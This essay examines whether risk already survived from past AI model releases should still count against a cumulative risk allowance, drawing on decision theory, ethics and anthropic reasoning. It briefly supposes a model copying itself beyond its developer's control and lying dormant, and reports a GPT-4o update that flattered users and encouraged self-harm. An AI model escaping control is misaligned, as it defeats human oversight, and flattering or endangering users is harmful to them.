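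The calculation does not depend on risks society has already survived. If the decade passed safely and an identical 1% risk lay ahead, with the same value of remaining life, the answer would again be 15.8%. Jones's results therefore support heavy spending on safety, but they do not support keeping a running total of survived risk.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept for faster growth. In an AI takeover, AI makes society's key decisions beyond human control. Consumption grows by 1.75% a year without a takeover and might grow by 30% with a takeover by a well-aligned AI. If the AI is misaligned, humanity dies out immediately. The planner compares W₀, the value of the future without a takeover, with (1 − p)W_A, where p is the probability of misalignment and W_A is the value of the future if the AI is aligned.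 The highest acceptable risk is p = 1 − W₀/W_A, which is the release test solved for the hazard.

Under their preferred assumptions, which include a discount rate of 3% a year and a risk aversion of 1.5, the limit is 0.28%, or about one chance in 360. Risk aversion determines how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and the result is very sensitive to it. The planner would accept a 45% risk of extinction if risk aversion were 1, but only about 0.001% if it were 2. Above 1, utility has an upper limit, so even enormous wealth adds only a limited amount to a life that is already comfortable, while in extinction all of that life's value is lost. Growiec and Prettner urge caution about such results because it is unclear whether people's attitudes to their own consumption are a guide to how much extinction risk humanity should accept.

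The 0.28% limit also assumes that all the danger comes at the takeover. If extinction could come fifty years later, the planner would accept a 1.2% chance of it, alongside a 0.003% immediate risk. If the hazard kept rising as consumption grew, the planner would never accept the takeover under the preferred assumptions.

The 0.28% limit applies to one decision, not a series of gambles, and the next decision would have its own limit. Growiec and Prettner's figures imply that a society already growing at 30% a year would accept a risk of only about 0.017% to reach 40%, starting from the same level of consumption. The second limit is lower because the gain from the second gamble is much smaller, whether or not the society ran any risk to reach 30% growth. With a risk aversion of 1, the second limit would be about 14%, so forward-looking reasoning does not guarantee caution.

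### What the argument assumes

The argument holds only if the developer's aims stay the same. If they change between the first release and the eleventh, the plan that looked best at the start can differ from the choice that looks best later, even if every calculation is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of a person who wants to save for retirement but prefers one more small indulgence whenever there is a chance to save. A developer could likewise plan to stop after ten releases and then give extra weight to the revenue from an eleventh as its launch approaches.

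The aims must also be consistent with one another. The encyclopedia describes Warren Quinn's "self-torturer", who wears a device that delivers an electric current and receives $10,000 each time he permanently turns it up one setting. He can't feel the difference between neighboring settings, so each step seems worthwhile, but after a thousand steps he is in agony that no fortune could make up for. A developer who treated each 0.1% hazard as too small to matter could make the same mistake. The release test avoids it by deducting about 1.001 for that hazard every time, provided the developer makes the deduction.

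The estimates must also be unbiased. With W at 1,000, a model with a benefit of 1.1 is worth releasing only if its hazard is below about 0.11%. Suppose a developer puts the hazard at 0.1% when it is really 0.3%. The release seems to gain 0.1 but loses about 1.9. If the developer makes the same error with every model, the losses accumulate even though each release appears to pass.

Finally, the argument assumes a single decision-maker who counts all the gains and all the losses. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the planner counts the loss from a catastrophe twice because both players suffer it, but a player who cared only about its own loss would count it once. Growiec and Prettner expect that the real decision will fall to a few political leaders or heads of AI companies, who may be unusually tolerant of existential risk and under pressure from competitors. A developer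 who received the whole benefit of a release but counted only a tenth of the world's loss would set W at 100 and accept a 0.1% risk of catastrophe for a benefit of just over 0.1.

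## Views on which risk already borne still counts

The argument that survived risk no longer counts depends on separability, the assumption that a chooser can ignore outcomes that are no longer possible when comparing options. Some decision theorists reject that assumption, and some moral philosophers think that exposing people to danger matters even if nobody gets hurt. Either position might give a survivor a reason to keep counting past risk.

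### Risk as something consumed

Many people make choices that violate separability. In a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, one of 100 tickets is drawn, and a player chooses between $1 million for certain and a gamble. The gamble pays $1 million on tickets 1 to 89, $5 million on tickets 90 to 99, and nothing on ticket 100. Most people take the certain million. A second choice is the same except that tickets 1 to 89 pay nothing under either option, so the player chooses between $1 million on tickets 90 to 100 and $5 million on tickets 90 to 99. Most people now choose the $5 million option.

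The two choices differ only in what tickets 1 to 89 pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same under both options. If separability held, those tickets would not affect the comparison, so the player would choose the safer option both times or neither time.

*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) considers a player who learns, before choosing, that the winning ticket is one of the last eleven. The choice is now the same in both versions, between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. A player who looks only ahead will decide the same way both times, and so will abandon the plan they preferred at the start in one of them. Critics had taken this inconsistency as evidence that the preferences are irrational. Machina replied that the critics were applying separability halfway through the sequence to someone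 who had never accepted it. For such a person, a risk borne but not realized is "gone in the sense of having been consumed" (quoted in Thoma, 2018, *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*), and it can still affect the choice.

Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* explains this with a function V that gives the player's ranking of whole gambles. At the later choice, the player still compares whole gambles, including the part that can no longer happen. In the first version, the player compares V($1 million, 0.89; $1 million, 0.11) with V($1 million, 0.89; G, 0.11), where G is the 10/11 chance of $5 million. The player made the same comparison at the start, so the answer is the same. Carrying out the plan takes no willpower because the player's preferences have not changed.

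After ten safe releases, a ledger keeper could compare the whole series of ten with the whole series of eleven. A keeper who prefers any series within the 1% allowance to any series over it will reject an eleventh release that takes the total over 1%. This is the conditional rule, and the keeper follows it without regret.

### The mother and the coin

In Machina's best-known example, a mother has two children, Abigail and Benjamin, and one treat that she can't divide. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either child directly. *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework* (Etchart-Vincent, 2002) retells a version in which heads means that Abigail gets the treat. The coin lands heads, and Benjamin asks for another toss.

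If only the future counts, Benjamin has a good argument for tossing the coin again. Before the first toss, his mother preferred a toss to giving the treat to Abigail, and the treat, the children and the coin haven't changed. She refuses because he has already had his chance.

Her original preference violates Independence. She is indifferent between giving the treat to Abigail and giving it to Benjamin, so Independence implies that a coin toss giving it to Abigail on heads and Benjamin on tails is no better than giving it to Abigail for certain, but she prefers the toss.

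If she gave in and tossed once more after heads, Abigail would need two heads in a row. Her overall chance would be 1/4 and Benjamin's 3/4, which is no longer fair. A mother who looked only ahead would have the same reason to toss a third time and a fourth, so neither child would ever get the treat. The reset rule fails in a similar way, because it never ends the series.

In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson defend preferences like the mother's. They suggest that a chance of getting something can be valuable in itself, and that the first increase in someone's chance is worth more than the last. If a half-chance of a treat is worth more than half as much as a certain treat, two half-chances are worth more than one certain treat and no chance of another, so the toss is better than a direct gift.

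Their theory also explains why the mother should keep to the result. In one of their examples, a decision-maker can either give a good to one person outright or toss a coin between two others, which would leave whoever receives it slightly worse off. Once the coin has landed, it would be more efficient to ignore it and give the good to the first person. But the two others benefited from having a real chance, and ignoring the coin would destroy that benefit. A decision-maker who cares about chances therefore still has a reason to follow the result after the toss.

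Bradley and Stefánsson do not extend this defense to the Allais case. Someone who picks the certain million to avoid risk or regret can still avoid both by picking it after learning that the ticket is one of the last eleven. What might have happened on the other 89 tickets doesn't change that. Bradley and Stefánsson think such a person should expect to choose the safe option later and plan accordingly, even though the person would choose differently if everything had to be settled at the start.

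A developer who limits total risk out of caution is closer to the Allais player than to the mother. After ten safe releases, caution can reduce only future risk. Fairness would be a better reason to count past risk, but the mother is being fair to two children who want the same treat, and a second toss would give some of Abigail's chance to Benjamin. Human extinction would kill everyone, so an eleventh release doesn't favor people who did well out of the first ten over people who did badly.

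If the releases endangered different people, past exposure would matter more. Residents of a region that had hosted five hazardous trials could fairly ask for the sixth to be held elsewhere. Their argument would support sharing the risk among regions, but it wouldn't limit how many trials there should be.

### Keeping to a plan one no longer prefers

Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice leads to similar behavior for a different reason. As Lotito describes it, a resolute person picks the best plan at the start, foresees that a later step will look unattractive when it comes, and takes that step anyway. Unlike Machina's player, who still prefers the planned step when the time comes, a resolute person may not prefer it.

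Lotito illustrates the difference with an example from the economist Peter Hammond. Someone would most like to take an addictive drug for a while and then stop, but knows that once addicted they will want to continue. A myopic person starts and becomes an addict. A sophisticated person predicts this and never starts, while a resolute person starts and then stops as planned.

A developer might want to keep the total risk from a series of releases within 1% but, after each safe release, find the next one attractive on its own. A myopic developer keeps releasing. A sophisticated developer foresees that the first release would lead to a series far above the limit, so it never begins. A resolute developer makes ten releases and stops.

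According to Etchart-Vincent, McClennen favors being resolute because a person's earlier and later selves can both expect to gain by cooperating. The resolute developer gets the benefits of ten releases, which the sophisticated one gives up. But by the time the eleventh model is ready, those benefits are secure, and holding the model back adds nothing to them. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, which Etchart-Vincent cites, has the same structure. A rich man offers a large sum to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink an unpleasant toxin the next day, and he pays before the time comes to drink it. Forming the intention earns the money, but by the next day the person has no reason left to drink.

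Resolute choice also doesn't set a limit on total risk. If the developer initially planned to make every release that passes the forward-looking test, being resolute means keeping to that plan. Resolute choice requires a ledger of past risk only if the best initial plan already capped total risk.

Even then, a resolute developer might reasonably reconsider the plan in light of new information. Lotito defines dynamic consistency as carrying out the plan one adopted at the start, setting aside changes that result from new information. Surviving ten releases isn't new information in this sense, because the plan already specified what to do in that event. A model far more valuable than anyone had imagined could count as new information.

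Thinking about a whole series can also make people bolder. Thoma's *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* discusses a colleague of the economist Paul Samuelson who refused a 50-50 bet to win $200 or lose $100 but said he would accept a hundred such bets. The hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and less than a 0.5% chance of an overall loss, because wins make up for losses. Thoma argues that a resolute person should judge each small gamble as part of a lifetime's series, and so usually be less cautious about it. The argument doesn't carry over to catastrophic risks, because no later success can make up for an extinction, so the risk builds up over the series.

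### The case for ignoring what can no longer happen

Hammond argues for the other side from two requirements. People should choose only for the sake of consequences, so it shouldn't matter whether they settle a plan in advance or decide step by step. They should also choose the option they prefer at each step. Under some technical assumptions, only expected utility maximizers can always meet both requirements. In this literature, "consequentialism" often means a narrower principle, that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. A keeper who refuses an eleventh release because of the first ten violates this principle.

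Brian Hedden gives a more radical reason to ignore the past. In *Time-slice rationality*, he argues that a person's relation to their own past or future self is not importantly different, when judging rationality, from their relation to someone else. A time-slice is a person at one moment. In *Reasons without Humans*, a critical review of Hedden's book, Lenman identifies two central claims: that all requirements of rationality concern a single time, and that people should treat their beliefs about their own attitudes at other times as they treat their beliefs about other people's attitudes.

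On this view, having made a plan before the first release is not in itself a reason to follow it when deciding about the eleventh. DiGiovanni, who defends Hedden's position in an online essay, compares an intention to one person's support for a social norm, which doesn't oblige anyone else to follow the norm. If two time-slices together produce a worse result than they could have, each may still have chosen well, since neither controlled the whole sequence. The keeper who pays to destroy the eleventh design because they expect to release it otherwise may therefore be rational.

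DiGiovanni accepts that an earlier self can make real commitments that constrain a later one. A law that made the eleventh release illegal would change the developer's options, and the developer would have to take it into account like any other fact. But on Hedden's view, neither the record of ten survived releases nor the memory of a plan could by itself require the developer to stop.

One objection is that planning seems to need at least some rules that connect different times. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues for a norm of filling in the details of partial plans. For example, a developer who has decided on ten releases over a decade must later decide which models to release and when. If there is such a norm, Hedden's first claim is too strong. But a duty to fill in a plan's details is weaker than a duty never to replace the plan, so the objection doesn't establish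 that developers must keep a ledger of past risk.

### What rationality permits

Thoma argues that neither side can show that the other is irrational. Rationality here means choosing good means to one's ends, so the answer depends on those ends.

A keeper might care about risks in their own right, as well as about what actually happens. If the keeper cares about the risks that are still open, releasing the eleventh model serves their present ends, even if it departs from the original plan. If the keeper cares about the whole series as it looked at the start, holding the model back is the right choice. According to Thoma, one requirement in Hammond's argument rests on the first concern and the other rests on the second. Someone with only one of these concerns has no reason to satisfy both requirements.

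If only outcomes are ends, attitudes to risk are just different ways of pursuing good outcomes, and Thoma thinks rationality leaves plenty of room for them. The Cookie Monster, who wants only cookies, could reasonably keep 40 cookies or stake them on a coin toss for 100. The keeper who pays a fee to destroy the eleventh design acts irrationally, but doesn't need separable preferences to avoid the loss. The keeper can avoid it by not paying, whether they later hold the model back or release it.

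Thoma's reply therefore defends someone who keeps a ledger of past risk against the charge of irrationality, but it gives a developer without a ledger no reason to start one. The defence is also limited, because Thoma excludes extreme attitudes to risk. Someone who has used up their risk allowance must refuse even a release that would end all disease, which looks extreme.

A hard limit also violates continuity, another axiom of expected utility theory, which requires, roughly, that a small enough change in probability never overturns a strict preference. Suppose two series each carry exactly a 1% risk, but one has large benefits and the other has small ones. The first is better, but adding any further chance of catastrophe, however small, puts it over the limit and makes it worse. Etchart-Vincent uses the term "non-expected-utility" for preferences that violate Independence but satisfy continuity,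 so the term doesn't cover a hard limit. Machina's defense of non-separable preferences doesn't explain why a reasonable person's preferences would change so abruptly at 1%.

Nor does every departure from separability give past risk a role. *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* examines Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, in which a cautious person gives less weight to good outcomes that are not certain. In one standard version, the weight is the square of the probability. Suppose that a series ends either in catastrophe, worth zero, or in a safe future worth W, and let s be the chance of surviving the first ten releases. Stopping after ten is worth s²W. Making an eleventh release with hazard h and benefit b is worth s²(1 − h)²(W + b). The s² cancels, and the developer should release if

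(1 − h)²(W + b) > W.

If W is 1,000 and h is 0.1%, the benefit must exceed about 2.003, twice the 1.001 that an expected utility maximizer would require. This developer is more cautious about every release, but still doesn't need a record of past ones.

Past risk matters if the penalty grows with the square of the total ex ante probability. The eleventh release would then incur about 21 times the penalty of the first, since it raises the total from 0.9955% to 1.09% instead of from zero to 0.1%. The keeper would need to remember the earlier risks and apply a rising penalty to new ones, but could still approve an eleventh release that was good enough.

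### An experiment on closed possibilities

In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) tested whether people keep to a plan after part of a gamble has been resolved. They ran the experiment in Rotterdam in March 2018 with 157 participants.

A bag held 200 numbered cards, of which 66 were red and 134 were blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Each color had as many odd cards as even ones. Participants chose a color to bet on if the winning card was odd and a color to bet on if it was even, and a correct bet paid €10. Choosing red in both cases gave 66 winning cards. Choosing blue for odd and yellow for even gave exactly 67, half of the 134 blue and yellow cards, whatever the mix of the two colors. The odds of this mixed bet were therefore known and slightly better than red's.

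After participants had chosen, they heard whether the card was odd or even and chose again. If it was odd, the mixed bet could no longer pay on yellow, which left a bet on blue with unknown odds, while red still had 33 winning cards out of 100. Someone who disliked unknown odds would switch to red if they looked only ahead, but stay with blue if they still judged the bet as a whole.

Of the 51 participants who had shown a dislike of unknown odds in a separate test, 47% violated dynamic consistency and 26% violated consequentialism. Violations of dynamic consistency were more common among the 22 who had chosen a mixed bet, of whom 17 switched to red after the announcement and four kept to their plan. Across all participants, 66.2% were dynamically consistent and 73.2% were consequentialist. The share who were dynamically consistent falls to 38.9% if those who bet on red from the start, a worse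 bet than the mixed one, are excluded.

These results suggest that few people feel the way Machina's player does about closed possibilities, but they are weak evidence about catastrophic risk. The wrong choice cost about five cents on average, and the closed possibility was a lost chance to win, whereas surviving a release means escaping a danger. Participants also didn't know they would choose twice, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would have resolved to keep to a plan. And how people choose doesn't establish whether choosing that way is reasonable.

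### Whether a survived risk leaves a debt

Moral arguments for counting past risk start from the people exposed to it. In *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003), the legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein argues that exposing someone to a risk of harm is itself a harm, separate from any injury that may follow. On this view, people have an interest in their prospects as well as in how things turn out, and a person with worse prospects is worse off in that respect. If so, ten AI releases that each risked a catastrophe have harmed everyone slightly, even if no catastrophe occurred.

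Stephen Perry, a philosopher of tort law, argued against this idea in *Risk, Harm, and Responsibility* (1995). One difficulty is that a person's risk depends on how much the assessor knows. Suppose one in a hundred people exposed to a chemical falls ill, but a certain worker has a gene that makes them immune. Doctors who don't know about the gene will say the worker ran a 1% risk, yet the chemical did not worsen the worker's prospects.

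This objection is especially strong for AI releases, because much of a 0.1% hazard may reflect uncertainty about what a model is already like, just as the worker's 1% reflects ignorance about a gene. If the model was harmless all along, it is hard to say whose interests its release set back. The objection is weaker if the danger depended on real chance, such as whether a particular criminal got access to the model.

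Even if Finkelstein is right that exposing people to risk harms them, the harm from past releases doesn't obviously count against the next one. People who harm others usually owe them repair, such as compensation or an apology, but a developer could owe the public this and still be free to release an eleventh model. The eleventh model would also harm people by exposing them to risk, so the developer should include that harm in the release test and require a larger benefit. If the first and eleventh models were equally hazardous, the added harm would be the same for both.

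A person can also wrong others without harming them, as a drunk driver wrongs other road users even if he gets home without an accident. But the charges on a ledger are for releases that the regulator approved. If those releases were justified, the developer has no wrong to make up for. If they weren't, the regulator should have stopped them at the time, whatever the balance was.

### Adding up risks that are each acceptable

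Frank Jackson and Michael Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) considers theories that absolutely forbid killing an innocent person. Since people are rarely certain who is innocent, a defender of such a theory might forbid only acts whose chance of killing an innocent person exceeds some threshold.

In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier, who is probably a murderer but may be innocent. A second skier is about to do the same to another ten. Suppose the threshold is 5% and each skier has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. Each shot is permissible on its own, but the chance of killing at least one innocent person by shooting both is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so the theory seems to forbid shooting both.

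In *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* (2008), Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch reply that the threshold should apply to each potential victim separately. They argue that the ban on killing protects individuals and that neither skier faces more than a 4% chance of being wrongly killed, so there is no reason to add the two chances together.

Their reply is less helpful to a developer. Looking at individuals separates the risks of the two shots because the skiers are different people, but each AI release endangers largely the same people. The risks of the releases therefore add up for each of them, and a threshold applied to each person could still rule out an eleventh release.

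A remaining question is whether past acts belong in the sum. Suppose the shooter kills the first skier, learns for certain that he was a murderer, and only then sees the second. The chance of killing an innocent person is now 4%. If the first shot still counted, the shooter would have to let the second group of ten die because of a risk already known to have harmed no innocent person, which seems hard to justify to those ten.

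Everyday risks raise the same doubt. If each car trip has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a pedestrian, 20,000 trips have a total chance of about 2%. A 2% limit that counted past trips would require a careful driver to stop driving after several decades, while an equally dangerous beginner could continue. Most people would find that absurd and consider only how safely each of them drives now.

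There is still some reason to count past risk. A developer that ignores it can carry out a forbidden plan through a series of permitted steps, which was Jackson and Smith's original worry. The developer's later choices also help determine what risk it imposed at the start. If it was always going to make eleven releases, people faced the combined risk of all eleven, even if it told them it would stop at ten. They could complain that it had misled them, but that complaint is about the promise, and it would be weak if the developer had said from the beginning that it would judge each release separately.

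### Whose account the charges go on

The arguments about rationality and the arguments about morality differ on whose past risks should be added together. Machina's player and McClennen's resolute chooser each keep to their own plan, which suggests a separate account for each developer. But if ten developers each used all of a 1% allowance, the total chance of catastrophe would be about 9.6%, and the public would be exposed to all of it. A threshold that protects the public would therefore need a single account for the whole industry, and a new company might find the allowance used up before it had released anything.

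A regulator could keep such an account, but it would be setting a limit on other people's behalf and would have to decide whose attitude to risk the account should reflect. Machina's player doesn't face this problem because he already has preferences about the whole gamble. Hedden's view is also easier to accept when applied to a regulator than to a person, because the officials who review the eleventh release may not be the people who set the allowance. In that case, they can ask why they should be bound by a figure they didn't choose.

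If the account is meant to protect individuals, the total risk it allows would also grow as new generations replace old ones. Suppose that nobody should face more than a 1% risk of catastrophe from AI in an 80-year lifetime. Someone born after the tenth release has the full 1% left, while older people have almost none. A new release would endanger both, so developers would have to wait until the older generation had died before starting again. If they spread the risk evenly, they could impose about 0.0126% a year indefinitely. No one would exceed the personal limit, but the chance of catastrophe over 800 years would be about 9.6%.

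A risk allowance that never renews has to protect something that lasts as long as the series of releases, such as humanity. A regulator could reasonably want to keep the total risk to humanity, judged from the start, below 1%. But if its aim is for humanity to survive, then after ten safe releases only the risk still to come matters to that aim.

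## What survival settles and what stays outstanding

Saying "we survived it" conflates two questions that determine how much risk remains after ten safe releases. The first is whether the danger from those ten releases is over. The second is whether their safe record is evidence that such releases are less dangerous than the developer thought, which would be a reason to lower its estimate for the eleventh.

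### Dangers that end and dangers that continue

Gan distinguishes the state hazard of having a model in the world from the step hazard of advancing to a stronger one, a distinction that comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* illustrates state risk with an asteroid strike, which is more likely by 2030 than by 2029 because the Earth is exposed for another year. The size of a step risk generally doesn't depend on how long the step takes.

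In Gan's model, the hazard per month is

[h(F) + k(F)v]e^(−S),

where F is the capability of the strongest model, v is the speed at which capability is rising, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The first term, h(F), is the state hazard, and the second, k(F)v, is the step hazard. Safety knowledge reduces both in the same proportion.

If the developer stops advancing, v falls to zero and the step hazard disappears, but the state hazard continues. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds only about 0.018 to cumulative hazard, because the first model is not very dangerous. By the end, the state hazard is about 0.6 a month, even after allowing for what the developer has learned about safety. Keeping the final model in the world for a month, with no further safety progress, would carry a 45% chance of catastrophe.

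These figures follow from the AI Futures Project's judgments and from Gan's assumption that state and step hazard are equal at full speed. Nobody has measured the real split. The EA Forum entry calls AI perhaps the clearest example of a step risk, which would mean that most of the danger from a release ends early. If Gan's even split is more accurate, much of the danger lasts as long as the model is in use.

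Even the risk from a single step, such as a training run, can outlast that step. A model might copy itself beyond the developer's control during training and do nothing noticeable for years, much as a dose of radiation can cause cancer decades later. After a safe launch, the risk from a step is therefore spent only if nothing that happened during the step can still lead to catastrophe.

### Models that nobody can recall

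A developer that runs a model on its own computers can end most of the state hazard by switching the model off, provided no copies exist elsewhere. The developer loses this option if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, because anyone can then download the model, change it and pass it on.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it ran itself. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the model's weights and users were downloading them more than 3 million times a month. Even if OpenAI stopped offering the model, people could keep using and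 sharing their copies.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that developers also can no longer see how people use a published model, and that a fix protects only the users who choose to install it. This is a limit of Gan's model, in which new safety knowledge lowers the hazard of the AI system already in use. Gan's model also counts state hazard only for the strongest current system, so an old system stops adding danger once a stronger one replaces it. That assumption doesn't fit old copies of published weights either.

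The hazard from those copies can also rise after publication. Users can train a model further to remove its safeguards or add harmful capabilities, and Casper and colleagues report that thousands of published text models have versions made specifically to disable safeguards. The hazard can fall too, as people build better defenses, sometimes with the help of open models. A ledger keeper would have to update the estimate as conditions change.

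The catastrophic risk that remains after a model is published depends on what the model can do, and a weak model may add almost none. For the largest models, Tse and colleagues expect misuse to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and modifying such models takes substantial computing power and expertise. They also find no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes a loss of control more likely than a closed release would. They are concerned with misuse and accidents, so the clearest case for still counting the risk is a model that could help someone carry out a catastrophic attack.

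### Keeping closed and outstanding entries apart

A ledger can record both kinds of risk if each entry has two parts. Suppose a developer releases one model a year, each with a cumulative hazard of 0.1%, of which 0.06% comes at launch and 0.01% in each of the next four years. After that, the model can do no more harm. Just before the sixth release, the entries are as follows.

| Release | Years since launch | Closed | Outstanding |
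|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 0.10% | 0 |
| Second | 4 | 0.10% | 0 |
| Third | 3 | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| Fourth | 2 | 0.08% | 0.02% |
| Fifth | 1 | 0.07% | 0.03% |
| Total | | 0.44% | 0.06% |

Under the conditional rule, both columns count towards the ex ante probability of the whole series, so about half of a 1% allowance is left for new releases. The reset rule restores only the 0.44% that has been survived, which leaves the developer about 0.94% for new releases. Restoring the full 1% would mean ignoring the risk that is still outstanding.

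Canceling an entry is also different from closing it. If the developer permanently shuts down its fifth model a year after launch, nobody will face the remaining 0.03% risk. The keeper can return that amount to the balance even under the conditional rule, because the series as a whole has become safer. The keeper can't do this if the developer has published the weights.

Outstanding exposure matters on the forward-looking view because it concerns future consequences. A developer who can switch a model off can decide each year whether to keep running it. If the future is worth 1,000 and the model's state hazard is 0.01% a year, another year of use is worthwhile only if its benefit is at least 0.1. A developer who publishes the weights gives up that yearly choice and must therefore weigh the danger of all the later years before publishing.

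A hazard g from old copies that the developer can no longer affect doesn't necessarily make a forward-looking developer more cautious about the next model. If a later catastrophe would destroy the new model's benefits along with everything else, g reduces the value of releasing the model and the value of holding it back by the same proportion, so it cancels out of the release test. It no longer cancels if the new model changes g, for example by helping criminals modify the old copies or by helping defenders stop them. But someone who limits the total risk still ahead must subtract g from that limit whether or not the models interact.

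### What ten safe releases show about the hazard

A survivor can also learn something about the size of the risk. Under Bayes's theorem, a hypothesis gains probability to the extent that it made the evidence likely. If every release has the same unknown hazard θ, the chance of surviving ten is (1 − θ)¹⁰, so survival makes low values of θ more probable.

The size of the change depends on what the developer believed beforehand. A Beta(1, 99) distribution is a convenient way to describe those beliefs. It spreads probability over all possible hazards but puts most of it near zero, with an average of 1%. After n safe releases, it becomes Beta(1, 99 + n), with an average of 1/(100 + n). Ten safe releases therefore lower the estimate from 1% to 1/110, or about 0.91%, and halving the original estimate would take a hundred. The change is small because the developer already expected to survive. Under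 the original beliefs, the chance of ten safe releases was 99/109, or about 91%.

A developer who doesn't want to choose a starting distribution can ask which hazards would have made ten survivals improbable. With a hazard of about 26% per release, a developer would survive ten releases only 5% of the time, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. Ten survivals therefore rule out hazards above 26% at 95% confidence, but no lower hazards. Ruling out hazards above 1% would take 299 safe releases, and ruling out those above 0.1% would take 2,995.

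Ruling out a hazard at 95% confidence does not mean being 95% sure that the hazard is lower. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, illustrates the difference with a medical test. A patient who was very likely to have a disease may still probably have it after a negative result, even if the result is strong evidence against it. Similarly, someone who began 99% sure that each release had a 30% hazard, and thought there was a 1% chance that the hazard was 0.1%, would still be about 74% sure of the higher figure after ten safe releases.

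Survival is most informative for someone who thinks both very high and very low hazards are plausible. If hazards of 30% and 0.1% per release seemed equally likely at first, ten safe releases reduce the probability of the higher figure to under 3%. But if the two figures are 1% and 0.1%, the probability of the higher one falls only from 50% to 47.7%. The second comparison matters more to a developer with a 1% allowance, because it determines whether the allowance covers one release or ten.

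### Why stronger models weaken the inference

These calculations assume that every release has the same hazard, but developers usually release new models because they are more capable than the old ones. In Gan's scenario, the hazard at full speed rises from 0.0047 to 1.20 a month over 18 months. Three quarters of the cumulative hazard comes after month 15.1. A world that reaches that point safely has survived a 29% risk but faces a 65% risk in the remaining three months.

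A long safe record can come just before a very dangerous release. Suppose the first release has a hazard of 0.01% and the hazard doubles with each release. The developer has about a 90% chance of surviving the first ten releases, almost the same as under the Beta(1, 99) beliefs. The eleventh release then has a hazard of just over 10%, but someone who held the Beta(1, 99) beliefs and assumed a constant hazard would estimate it at 0.91% from the same record.

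Safety research could offset this rise, but what researchers learn from weak AI models may not apply to strong ones. Gan tests a version of the model in which half of all safety knowledge loses its value as capability rises over the scenario. A developer then can't assume that methods that worked on the first ten AI models will work on the eleventh.

A rough way to allow for such differences is to count each past release as only part of a trial. If ten releases of weaker models provide as much evidence about the eleventh model as two releases of that model would, the Beta(1, 99) estimate falls only to 1/102, or 0.98%. The right discount depends on how similar the models are, which we can't infer from the number of safe releases.

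*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that people should not mistake the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models for evidence of safety. This is reasonable as a warning about future models, but too strong if taken literally. Years of use without a catastrophe do provide some evidence about the models people have been using, though little about models with new capabilities.

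### Whether survivors can learn from surviving

A more fundamental objection is that survivors can only observe survival. If a release had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it, so it may seem that any observer would find a safe record, however dangerous the releases were.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) gives an early version of this argument, using P for the probability of a natural catastrophe and Q for the probability that humans survive it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that destroy observers. Their example has P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1 in each period. Among worlds that survive a period, the share that had a catastrophe in it is

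PQ/(1 − P + PQ) = 0.05/0.55 = 1/11.

The true probability is 5.5 times the frequency survivors would typically see. When Q is zero, survivors never find a catastrophe in their past. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should place no confidence in estimates based on history for events certain to cause human extinction.

Thomas replies that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on whether they could have had different evidence. In Thomas's example, Jack lives on Earth, where supervolcanoes sometimes erupt and may end all life. Jill lives on Mars, and would have survived to study the Earth's history even if an eruption had killed everyone on Earth. Jill should clearly treat the Earth's long survival as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack knows everything she knows about the Earth. They differ only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is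 Jill, which has no bearing on how often deadly eruptions happen, so Jack should draw the same conclusion.

The opposing intuition comes from cases such as a fishing net with six-inch holes. Someone who catches only large fish with it learns nothing about how many small ones are in the pond. But if an expert designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, the large holes would be good evidence that there are no small fish, even though the net could never have caught one. For Jack, the fact that anyone is alive on Earth is like the large holes. It limits what he could find in the historical record, but it is also evidence.

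The factor of 5.5 correctly gives the frequency that survivors should expect if they already know P, but Jack knows the frequency and wants to estimate P. Suppose he finds two eruptions in 22 periods, or one in eleven. If P were 0.5, the chance of surviving all 22 periods would have been about two in a million. With P at 1/11, it would have been about 15%. Once Jack counts his survival as well as the number of eruptions, the evidence favors 1/11 over 0.5 by about 5,150 to 1. Two heads in 22 coin tosses would be equally strong evidence about the coin. The risk of extinction doesn't affect the comparison because, given two eruptions, the chance that neither was fatal is Q², whatever P is.

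Thomas finds the same mistake in a 2019 estimate of natural extinction risk by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall. Humanity's survival for about 200,000 years supports an annual extinction rate of one in 100 million about a million times more strongly than a rate of seven in 100,000. To correct for observer selection, the three researchers took it as given that humans had lasted long enough to study their own past. If that takes 200,000 years, the survival record fits every extinction rate equally well. Thomas thinks this correction discards the evidence that should count. A developer would also discard it by taking for granted that someone is still alive to keep the ledger.

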